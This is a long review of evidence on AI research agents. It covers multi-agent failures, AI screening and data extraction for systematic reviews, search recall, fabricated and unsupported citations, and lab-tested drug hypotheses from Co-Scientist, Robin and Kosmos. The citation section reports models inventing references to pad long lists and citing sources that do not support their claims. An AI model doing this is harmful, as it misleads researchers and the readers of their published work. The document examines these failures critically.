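Mistakes can also pass from one agent to the next unchecked. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, catalogues how teams of agents fail. The collection has 1,642 traces from seven team frameworks and 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). In an earlier set of more than 200 traces, 42% of failures involved poor specification, such as an ambiguous prompt or a badly defined role, 37% involved misalignment between agents, and 21% involved inadequate checking, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These are shares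 of the failures in team runs, so they don't show that single agents fail less, and an ambiguous prompt can mislead a single agent too.

Criticism can cause errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A referee agent in the minimum-wage project could fail in the same way if it read only the draft and not the regression output.

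Checking seems to help on average. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, designs with an orchestrator or debate reduced factual errors by 22.7% compared with a single agent, while independent agents made slightly more. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated ones 4.4 times, but those figures are estimates of extra work in the traces.

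### Do different models bring different ideas?

A team might produce more varied ideas if its members ran on models from different companies. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested this with 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They gave each model 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and asked for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. They converted each hypothesis to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 the highest possible score.

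Hypotheses from different providers were almost as similar to each other as repeated answers from one model. In materials science, the similarity scores were 0.64 across providers and 0.72 within one model. In biology, they were 0.69 and 0.76. Bisht and colleagues also estimated that ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas in materials science, while ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. In biology, the estimates were 2.6 and 3.1.

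So mixing providers adds some variety, but much less than one might expect from the number of models. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker support for a hypothesis than agreement among independent researchers, and models that review one another's work may share mistakes for similar reasons. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training models to give answers people prefer pushes them towards consensus. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the cause. Some overlap was also inevitable, since all the hypotheses about a paper had to extend that paper.

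The models in this experiment answered a prompt and could not search or learn from results. In AutoScientists, copies of a single model tried ideas that the lone agent never proposed, perhaps because they had different tasks and could see one another's results. The variety of agents' ideas may depend more on what the agents have read and tried than on which company made them. In a small test on web research, Kim and colleagues found little benefit from mixing models. Mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model, and mixed teams of peers gained just 2 points.

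### Does structure hold capable models back?

Some people who build agents argue that elaborate roles and procedures helped weaker models but now hinder capable ones. But Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argue that better models won't be enough to eliminate failures in teams of agents, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organization.

One group's experience with its own agents, such as the Purdue team's work with swarms, can suggest that simpler setups work better, but it isn't a controlled test. If a group stops assigning roles to its agents when it switches to a newer model, any improvement could come from the model rather than the simpler setup.

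The closest controlled evidence partly supports the case for simplicity. Wang and colleagues replaced the shared forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports. On all three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse than both the unmanaged teams and the separate agents. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's findings only through it. But the agents used a mid-sized model, so the test can't show that structure becomes more harmful as models improve.

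Samway and colleagues found that more guidance helped GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in their main tests. When a lead agent had few instructions and could keep working while its helpers ran, it often acted on partial results or finished before the helpers did. It scored about 6 points lower than a lead that had to wait. The gap closed when the lead was told to collect every report first.

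## Do they speed up literature reviews, and how complete are the results?

AI systems save time in some stages of a literature review, most clearly in extracting data from papers. They can also match or beat human reviewers at sorting papers already collected. They are much worse at finding papers, so a review that relies on them for its search may miss half the evidence without anyone noticing.

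The most demanding kind of literature review is the systematic review, which follows a written plan so that someone else can repeat it. Suppose a team reviews studies of the minimum wage and teenage employment. It first searches several databases, which may return thousands of records. It then screens the records, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and keeps the studies that meet its criteria. In data extraction, it copies each study's estimate, sample size and other details into a table. In synthesis, it combines the results in prose or in a meta-analysis, which pools the estimates into one. The process often takes more than a year.

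Researchers usually test AI on one of these stages at a time, and many of the systems they test follow a fixed order of steps. The results are therefore better evidence of what a research agent could do at each stage than of how well it would manage a whole review.

### What one missing study can do

Recall is the share of relevant studies that a search or screening step finds. Precision is the share of returned studies that are relevant. Medical researchers usually call recall "sensitivity", and they also report specificity, the share of irrelevant studies that screening correctly rejects.

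Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, and a screening program has a sensitivity (recall) of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. It keeps about 97 of the relevant records and 2.1% of the 9,900 irrelevant ones, or about 208, so its precision is 97 / (97 + 208), or 32%. The team will spend some time reading the 208 false positives and discarding them. Nobody will look again at the three relevant studies that the program rejected, so reviewers usually care more about recall than precision.

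Precision also depends on how rare the relevant studies are. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues tested screening on 23 reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. The best precision they report for a combination of screeners fell from 0.458 on a balanced test set to 0.145 on the full set of records. A tool that looks precise in a small demonstration may leave people with much more to read in a real review.

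How much a missing study matters depends on its size. A simple meta-analysis gives each study a weight of 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of its estimate, and then calculates

pooled estimate = Σ(weight × estimate) / Σ(weight)

pooled SE = 1 / √Σ(weight)

Suppose a review has 20 eligible minimum-wage studies. Nineteen are small, with standard errors of 0.2, and their average estimate is −0.10, meaning a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces teenage employment by 1%. Each has a weight of 25, for a total of 475. The last study is large, with a standard error of 0.05 and a weight of 400, and finds no effect. With all 20 studies, the pooled estimate is −0.054, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.121 to 0.012. The interval includes zero, so the review finds no clear effect.

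If the team misses the large study, the pooled estimate becomes −0.10, with an interval from −0.190 to −0.010, and the team concludes that minimum wages reduce teenage employment. Missing one of the small studies instead gives the same 95% recall but barely changes the result.

### Screening papers that someone has already found

Some of the best results for AI screening come from otto-SR, a workflow developed by a team under Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto. The team evaluated its own workflow in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025). Otto-SR used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for data extraction, according to the project's promotional page of the same title (2025).

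Cao and colleagues compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five published reviews. They treated the original reviewers' decisions, made after reading the full texts, as correct. Otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for the researchers, and specificity was about 98% for both. In the example with 100 relevant studies, otto-SR would miss about three and the researchers about 18.

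The team then ran otto-SR on all 12 reviews in an issue of Cochrane reviews, which covered 146,276 records. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After two people checked the output, the updated meta-analyses showed newly significant effects in two reviews and removed significance in a third, so studies that people miss can also change a review's conclusions.

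In June 2025, Cao and colleagues said this work took two days and replaced about 12 work-years. The work-years figure is based on an assumed rate of about one work-year per review, rather than on measured time. A revised abstract drops both figures and the word "superhuman". According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the team had not released otto-SR publicly as of 2026, which makes it hard for outsiders to replicate the results.

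The comparison also depends on who the human reviewers are. The software company Elicit reports a sensitivity of 98% for pairs of human reviewers screening full texts, far above the 81.7% in the otto-SR study. It reports 99.5% for its own tool on the same task, with about the same specificity. These are the vendor's figures, but they suggest that AI screening has a smaller advantage over a careful pair of reviewers than over one graduate student.

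*PARIS* (2026) reports that, in tests of 18 language models on three reviews, AI screening reduced one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%. Much of the variation depended on how people had worded the eligibility criteria. For instance, "studies of young workers" doesn't make clear whether a review of teenagers should include a study of 16-to-24-year-olds.

### Extracting the data

The best evidence on data extraction comes from six systematic reviews that were already under way. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two processes in these reviews, one done entirely by people and one in which Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. The study used three versions of Claude, the newest being 3.5 Sonnet. Adjudicators judged 9,341 data items from 63 studies without knowing which process had produced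 each entry.

The AI-assisted process was 91.0% accurate and the human-only process 89.0%. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study, which would come to about 34 hours in a review of 50 studies. That is substantial for one stage but small for a project that lasts a year. Gartlehner and colleagues say that tracking time consistently was difficult.

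A smaller trial assigned the tasks at random. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, asked five experienced reviewers in Japan to fill in forms about papers on mpox, an infectious disease. For some papers, the reviewers had a summary from OpenAI's o3. They averaged 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without it. After adjusting for differences between people and papers, Ishikane and colleagues estimated a saving of 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 17.3, so the summaries may not have saved any time.

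The trial had only 20 completed tasks and was designed to detect a saving of 10 minutes. The reviewers also had to assess each paper and propose a clinical action without AI help, so o3 could speed up only part of the work. The model saw only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, about half of an average-length paper. The result is weak evidence about the best AI extraction could do, but it suggests that a fast model may save little time when summarizing is only part of a task.

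Accuracy varies much more across other studies. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) checked two tools against data that two people had extracted from 30 articles. Elicit had 92% precision and 92% recall, and ChatGPT was slightly behind. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* reports an average accuracy of only 73% in a health-economics review, where a quarter of the cost figures were wrong. A cost may depend on the year, the currency and the expenses included, so there are more ways to extract the wrong figure.

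Both AI and people commonly leave things out. Missed items were the most frequent mistake in both of the processes that Gartlehner and colleagues compared. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) also found that three models extracting data for meta-analyses were mostly right in what they extracted but omitted key information. Prompts customized for the task raised recall by up to 15%. Checking each extracted entry against the paper catches wrong numbers but may not catch omitted outcomes.

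Nearly all these studies used models that are now several generations old, so current models may well do better. A team in Canada plans to test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 clinical trials and check whether it gives the same answers a month later and can find its own mistakes. The team's protocol, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), appeared in June, before any results.

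### Searching the open literature

Screening and extraction tests start with papers that people have already found. René Bekkers, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, tested the search step by asking AI search tools to find 48 known replication studies in research on charitable giving. He published the results in October 2026 and updated them in November, by which time he had tested fifteen tools.

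Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, that the best of fifteen tools, Google Scholar Labs, found about a third of the relevant studies. Most of the tools found fewer than ten studies, and all fifteen together found only half. Longer prompts with explanations and examples didn't help. Up to 70% of the results from LeapSpace, a tool from the publisher Elsevier, were false positives.

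These results don't contradict the high sensitivity of otto-SR, because the two tests measure different things. In a screening test, the program has to make a decision about every record, and a record that the original search missed isn't part of the test. In an open search, a tool can miss a study because its index doesn't include it, because the query doesn't match the study's wording, or because the tool stops after a short list of results. If screening follows search, the losses multiply:

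overall recall = recall of the search × recall of the screening

If a search finds half the relevant studies and screening keeps 96.7% of those, overall recall is about 48%. Even perfect screening would raise it only to 50%.

Many tools search open indexes that are smaller than Google Scholar, which Temple University's *AI Tools for Research* estimates has almost 400 million records. The Usher Institute at the University of Edinburgh warns its researchers that some tools rely on Semantic Scholar, a free index that leaves out certain publishers. According to the University of Tübingen's *AI Research Tool Overview*, most of the indexes consist mainly of English-language journal articles and cover books and work in other languages poorly. The overview predicts that the tools will work better in medicine and the natural sciences than in the social sciences.

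Charitable giving is a social-science topic, so Bekkers may have chosen a hard case. Replications can also be hard to recognize, since authors don't always use the word "replication" in a title or abstract. One test in one field can't establish a general recall rate. Still, fifteen tools missed half of an expert's existing list, and a user without that list couldn't tell that anything was missing.

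Gaps in an index also aren't random. A minimum-wage review might cover journal articles well but miss working papers and studies in other languages. If the missing studies tend to find smaller effects, the review's pooled estimate will be too large. Adding more journal articles would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

Some newer products combine AI search with the keyword searches that librarians use. Elicit's tool can search the medical database PubMed and the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, as well as its own collection of 138 million papers. The company claims 95% recall for this approach. This may be much better than asking a chatbot for papers, but the figure is the company's own and is weak evidence of how well the tool works outside medicine.

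### Writing the synthesis

OpenScholar answers scientific questions with citations. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built it at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026. The system first retrieves passages from a collection of 45 million open-access papers, supplemented by web and keyword searches. A second model ranks the passages by relevance. The language model then writes a draft, lists up to three ways to improve it, retrieves more passages if something is missing, revises the draft, and checks its citations.

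OpenScholar's builders asked 16 scientists to compare its answers with 108 answers from PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it used its own small model and 70% when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o alone about a third of the time. With its small model, OpenScholar also scored 7% higher on correctness than PaperQA2, an earlier literature system from 2024.

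Length may explain part of this preference. OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 words with one model and 1,447 with the other, compared with 424 for the human answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. OpenScholar's builders attribute the advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth. The extra material is useful if it is correct and relevant, but a preference test can't measure what both answers left out. The builders also say that such systems can't fully automate literature synthesis, according to Nature Asia.

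Writing a whole review is harder for an AI agent than answering a single question. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts* (2025), specialists refereed an AI-written review of how training one arm or leg can strengthen the other. Of the review's 62 citations, 52 were to open-access sources. The review also relied heavily on other reviews, listed some papers twice, and cited two preprints that differed meaningfully from the published articles. The referees concluded that the referencing undermined trust in the review. A system that reads mostly free papers can miss evidence even when everything it cites is real.

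### Where people have timed the work

Data extraction has the most timing evidence, and screening has a little. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that extraction took less than 14 minutes per study, including human review, which was 22 minutes faster than people working alone. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a test by the developers of the LEADS model, in which two researchers took 83 seconds per extraction task with AI help and 114 without it. Their accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85 with the help.

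*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes a screening test of a system called TrialMind, also run by the system's builders. Two participants picked the ten most relevant papers from lists of 100, and they took 44.2% less time and had better recall when TrialMind had ranked the list first. But picking ten papers is easier than screening for a real review, where a team has to decide on every record and doesn't know how many are relevant.

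Some impressive reported times do not include checking the output. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* reports that Claude took 89 seconds on average to extract data from a clinical trial, compared with 15 to 20 minutes by hand. The manual figure is a typical time, not one measured in the same test, and someone would still have had to find the 98 errors among the 1,873 items Claude extracted.

| Stage | Evidence on time | Main weakness |
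|---|---|---|
| Search | Tools respond quickly, but there is no timed comparison at equal recall | A fast search may miss half the studies |
| Screening | 44.2% less time in the TrialMind test | Two participants, an easier task, run by the builders |
| Extraction | Median saving of 41 minutes per study in six real reviews; 7.9 minutes in a small randomized trial | Difficult time tracking in the former; the latter is consistent with no saving |
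| Synthesis | Experts took about an hour to write each answer that OpenScholar competed with | Nobody timed how long a reader needs to check OpenScholar's answer |
| Whole review | Two days for 12 Cochrane reviews | The builders' own claim, set against an estimated human time |

### Invented references and unsupported claims

A citation can fail because the work doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. Invented references used to be very common. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Those models generated references from memory, and a system that searches first and cites what it finds should be much less likely to invent them.

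Recent tests of such systems find few invented references, at least when the lists are short. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports a cardiology test from July 2026 in which none of the tools invented a reference when asked for up to ten. When researchers asked for longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were fabricated, all of them after the eleventh item. The model may have invented references to fill the list once it ran out of real papers. Asking for "20 studies" on a narrow question is therefore riskier than asking for whatever studies exist.

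Research agents also cite real papers that are irrelevant to the question. *BizSage* (2026), a paper by the builders of the BizSage agent system, compares it with two rival systems on 20 literature surveys each. The rivals produced five and two invented references, and BizSage produced none. But about 40% of the valid references from one rival, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields, and a program that only checks whether references exist would not catch them.

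The more common failure is citing a real, relevant source that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with citations, and another language model checked the claims against the cited pages. For each proprietary model, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and it was only 24% for one open model.

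When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many passages. This matters especially for research agents, because long searches are one of their main advantages over an assistant that answers once.

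The exact rates are less certain. The judge counted unclear cases as unsupported, and the questions came from general web-research benchmarks. Other tests found that citations supported claims more often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The rates depend on the questions, the length of the report and how strict the judge is.

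Invented references have also spread into published papers, whose authors may have used any kind of AI tool. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references could not be matched even before language models became popular, because of typing errors or gaps in databases, so they counted only the increase over that earlier rate. By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, a repository of social-science preprints. They estimate about 147,000 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied.

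An audit in *The Lancet* found much lower rates, with at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' study had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% would mean roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. The Lancet audit counted references it identified as fabricated, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a total from the rise in unmatched references, which could include other kinds of error. The two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, but both show a steep rise.

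Smaller audits found the same trend in computing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 had at least one invented reference, and that half of those papers were from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number of invented references at a leading computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

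Journals catch few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the journal version. None of these audits of published papers measured how often a real reference fails to support the claim it is cited for, since that requires reading the source as well as finding it.

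## Have they made discoveries that hold up?

Research agents have proposed several ideas that passed a first laboratory test, and at least one that matched a result scientists had obtained but not yet published. None of these ideas has become a treatment. Most combine facts already in the literature, and the systems' builders or their collaborators ran nearly all the tests. The builders haven't published how many ideas failed, so the success rate is unknown.

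### Leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist

To find new uses for existing drugs, Gottweis and colleagues at Google gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. They then tested the five drugs that oncologists had picked for acute myeloid leukaemia, measuring how well laboratory-grown leukaemia cells survived rising concentrations of each. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited the cells. Some evidence already connected these drugs with leukaemia, so this was mainly a test of whether the system could pick good candidates from the literature.

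The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave it no expert feedback along the way. Experts picked three of its suggestions for testing. Two, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect. The third, KIRA6, blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Other researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in leukaemia, though not with KIRA6, and Co-Scientist rated the idea as only moderately new.

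The table gives the concentration of KIRA6 that halved the survival of each cell line. A useful cancer drug should harm cancer cells at a much lower concentration than it harms other cells.

| Cell line | Concentration (nanomolar) | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times lower |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | Slightly lower |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 | |
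| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | About 5 times higher |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | About 10 times higher |

Trade press reports repeat the 18-fold gap, but it applies to only one of the four leukaemia lines. KIRA6 harmed the control cells at lower concentrations than it took to harm two of the others. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. That is plausible, but they would need to test more cell lines of each kind to establish it.

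Co-Scientist also proposed seven combinations of drugs. Researchers can measure whether two drugs reinforce each other with the combination index:

CI = d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are the doses that achieve some effect together, and D₁ and D₂ are the doses each drug would need to achieve it alone. Suppose 10 units of one drug or 100 of another would kill half the cells, and 3 units of the first with 30 of the second do the same. The index is then 3/10 + 30/100 = 0.6. Any value below 1 means the drugs work better together than their separate effects would predict. In MOLM-13 cells, most responses to the combinations showed this synergy. In KG-1a cells the results were mixed, and some drugs worked against each other.

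The collaboration ran three independent experiments for each measurement, and the paper reports no repeat by an outside laboratory. It is also hard to tell how much Co-Scientist's ranking contributed. Any long list of drugs will include some that kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so the useful comparison would be with drugs the system had ranked low or drugs oncologists had picked without it.

### Liver scarring

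The liver study did compare Co-Scientist's choices with a person's. Liver fibrosis is scarring from long-term damage, and it has few treatments. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University chose the area to search by asking Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which affect gene activity without changing the genes' sequence, might contribute to fibrosis. The system suggested drugs against three targets: the proteins BRD4 and DNMT1, and a family of enzymes called histone deacetylases. Peltz reviewed the literature and chose two other targets, one of which had support from experiments in mice.

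Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested both sets of suggestions on organoids, tiny clusters of human cells that reproduce some of the liver's structure. They added one of the drugs and a protein that triggers scarring, and tracked the scarring by making the collagen-producing cells fluorescent. Three drugs that target BRD4 prevented scarring without harming the cells, as did vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks histone deacetylases. The drug that targets DNMT1 failed and was toxic, and neither of Peltz's choices worked.

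Luck could easily explain why two of the system's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did. Of the ten ways to choose three targets from these five, three include both that worked, so a random choice would have done as well 30% of the time. Peltz is also only one scientist, and some of the study's authors are Google employees.

Not everyone agrees that the suggestions were new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said that all the drugs were "well established to be antifibrotic", according to Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*. Peltz replied that the system's picks had worked and his own had not, although his had more evidence behind them. Google DeepMind adds that only a handful of papers had linked one of the drugs to liver fibrosis. These positions are compatible, because an idea in a few neglected papers isn't new,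 but a tool that finds it can still keep a researcher from overlooking it.

Google DeepMind also reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring, as measured by changes in chromatin, the packaging of DNA, rather than by the amount of scar tissue. The researchers added the drugs at the same time as the trigger, so they tested whether the drugs prevent scarring. Many patients already have scars when doctors diagnose them, and a drug that prevents new scarring may not remove existing scars.

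### A match with unpublished work

Co-Scientist's best-known result is an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread between bacteria. They can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. To spread, a cf-PICI makes its own shell to hold its DNA, but it has to take a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London wanted to know why cf-PICIs are found in so many species of bacteria when any one phage can infect only a few.

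Their group found the answer through experiments described in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025). The shells can join with tails from phages that infect unrelated species, and a different tail lets the DNA into a different kind of bacterium.

Penadés's group tested Co-Scientist on a question about gene transfer that the group had answered but not yet published. The researchers chose a question with a known answer because a new hypothesis can take decades to validate, as Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. Within two days, the system returned five ranked explanations, and the first was the group's own, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. Google did not have access to Penadés's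 computer, but he was so surprised by the result that he emailed the company to ask.

Critics object that much of the answer was already in print. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the researchers had withheld their results because of a pending patent, and concludes that the system could not have known about them. But the group's earlier paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023), had established that cf-PICIs need nothing from a phage except its tail. According to Kowatek, the researchers gave this paper to the system. Co-Scientist therefore already had the finding that cf-PICIs steal tails, and had to propose that they steal them from many different phages.

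Penadés accepts part of the objection. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said, and the system put the bits together. He also reports that other AI systems on the market at the time failed to find the answer, some even after reading the paper that described it.

The remaining step looks short in hindsight, but the experts had not taken it in 2023. They believed then that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and learned later that its shells can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Kowatek suggests that Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it missed the apparent restriction that held the researchers back. If so, ignoring a mistaken assumption helped here, but a system that ignored correct assumptions the same way would produce many bad hypotheses.

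The test has two other weaknesses. People who know an answer can unintentionally hint at it through their wording of the question or their choice of background paper. And the common comparison between the system's two days and the group's years is misleading, because the years included the experiments. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* describes the system as pointing within days to experiments that had taken years to establish. Starting with the hypothesis might have saved the group a good deal of time, but the researchers would still have had to do the laboratory work.

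This is decent evidence that Co-Scientist can combine published findings into a correct explanation that specialists had missed. It is much weaker evidence that the system can come up with an idea that has no close precedent.

### Robin and ripasudil

Robin's main result concerns ripasudil, the glaucoma drug it proposed after people named dry macular degeneration as the disease. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents* (2026) reports that in the team's follow-up tests, ripasudil increased phagocytosis (the process by which retinal cells engulf and clear debris) 1.89-fold compared with cells given only the solvent. This was more than an earlier candidate had achieved.

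Robin then suggested measuring which genes ripasudil affects. The scientists did so and found that the activity of ABCA1, a gene involved in transporting fats, had tripled. Researchers had already linked this gene to the risk of macular degeneration, which makes it a reasonable lead. But the result doesn't show that the increase in ABCA1 activity caused the improvement. To test that, the team could block ABCA1 and see whether ripasudil still worked.

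Human analysts confirmed Robin's conclusions from the same raw data, although Robin and a human analyst had disagreed widely about the size of ripasudil's effect. Reanalysis is a useful check on the analysis, but it can't reveal a fault in the experiment.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes ripasudil as a drug that nobody had previously proposed for this disease, but the strategy behind its use was older. In *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020) had already screened compounds for their ability to increase phagocytosis in the same type of retinal cell. The claim to novelty therefore rests on pairing a known drug with a known strategy.

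Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine reached a similar conclusion about both systems in a commentary for *Nature*. He wrote that their validated hypotheses largely recombine facts already in the literature, and he left open whether the systems can do more than that. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes most of the hypotheses as straightforward proposals that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. Human drug researchers also recombine known facts, and a treatment that works is just as useful to patients if the idea behind it was unoriginal. The criticism matters mainly for claims that these systems can do the most original parts of science.

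### From cells to patients

All of these drug results come from cells or organoids. Before doctors could use one of the drugs for its new purpose, researchers would normally have to test it in animals, find a safe and effective dose in people, and show in a controlled trial that it helps patients. An existing drug has a head start because its side effects are partly known. But ripasudil would still have to reach the retina in a sufficient dose, and clearing more debris would have to slow the loss of sight.

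Binimetinib shows how large the gap can be between lab results and benefit to patients. It was the most potent of the first five leukaemia drugs, with an effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. But in an earlier trial, it had limited benefit on its own for leukaemia patients who had a particular mutation and had already been through many treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, for whom it might work better.

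Later, though, the team asked the system for a more detailed clinical analysis, and it recommended binimetinib for frail patients who had been through many treatments, because the drug avoids certain dangerous interactions with antifungal drugs that these patients often take. That reason is sensible, but binimetinib had already produced disappointing results in a similar group of patients, and fewer interactions wouldn't make it more effective. Gottweis and colleagues present the analysis as a success. They are more cautious about the laboratory work, which they call a viability check and no substitute for preclinical and clinical testing.

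### Kosmos's seven findings

Kosmos works on existing data, so its findings need to be checked with other analyses or new experiments. Mitchener and colleagues, who built it, present seven findings. Three reproduce results that researchers had already obtained, and the builders count the other four as new contributions. Under their more detailed classification, however, two of those four add support to existing discoveries, one is a new method of analysis, and only one, about how neurons age, is a discovery that people had not made before.

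The three reproductions are fairly convincing as tests of data analysis. In the study of cooled mouse brains, nine of Kosmos's top 15 chemicals were also in the original researchers' top 15. In the solar-cell data, Kosmos identified the same main cause of failure, high humidity while the material is heated. It also noticed that the cells' current fell as the concentration of a solvent in the air rose. The original researchers had not reported this but confirmed it when they checked.

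The third reproduction concerned the wiring of brains in five species. Kosmos correctly found that the number of connections per neuron follows a log-normal distribution, in which most neurons have few connections and a small number have very many. But a statistical test led it to reject a similarity between species that was plain in its own graph, and some of its fitted values were impossible. A preprint with the answer was already online, so the models might have been trained on it. The team got the same main results when it repeated the run with models trained before the preprint appeared.

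#### A protein and scarring of the heart

The finding about the protein SOD2 is the best one to follow in detail because a human team did the same analysis. The aim was to find which proteins in the blood affect scarring of the heart muscle. If people with more of a protein have less scarring, the protein may protect them, but scarring may also change the protein's level, or something like diet may affect both.

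Mendelian randomization is a way around this problem. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, and some variants raise or lower the level of a protein throughout life. If people with a variant that raises SOD2 also have less scarring, then SOD2 may be the reason. For a single variant, the estimate is

effect of the protein = (effect of the variant on scarring) / (effect of the variant on the protein)

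If a variant raises the protein SOD2 by 0.5 units and lowers the measure of scarring by 0.115, the estimated effect is −0.115 / 0.5 = −0.23. This estimate is wrong if the variant also affects scarring in some way other than through SOD2.

People made most of the important choices in advance. They gave Kosmos two public datasets, one linking gene variants to protein levels and the other linking variants to a measurement from heart scans, and told it which software packages to use. Kosmos ran the analysis and estimated an effect of −0.231 for SOD2, compared with the human team's −0.258. Each analysis found 32 proteins with significant effects, 31 of which were the same.

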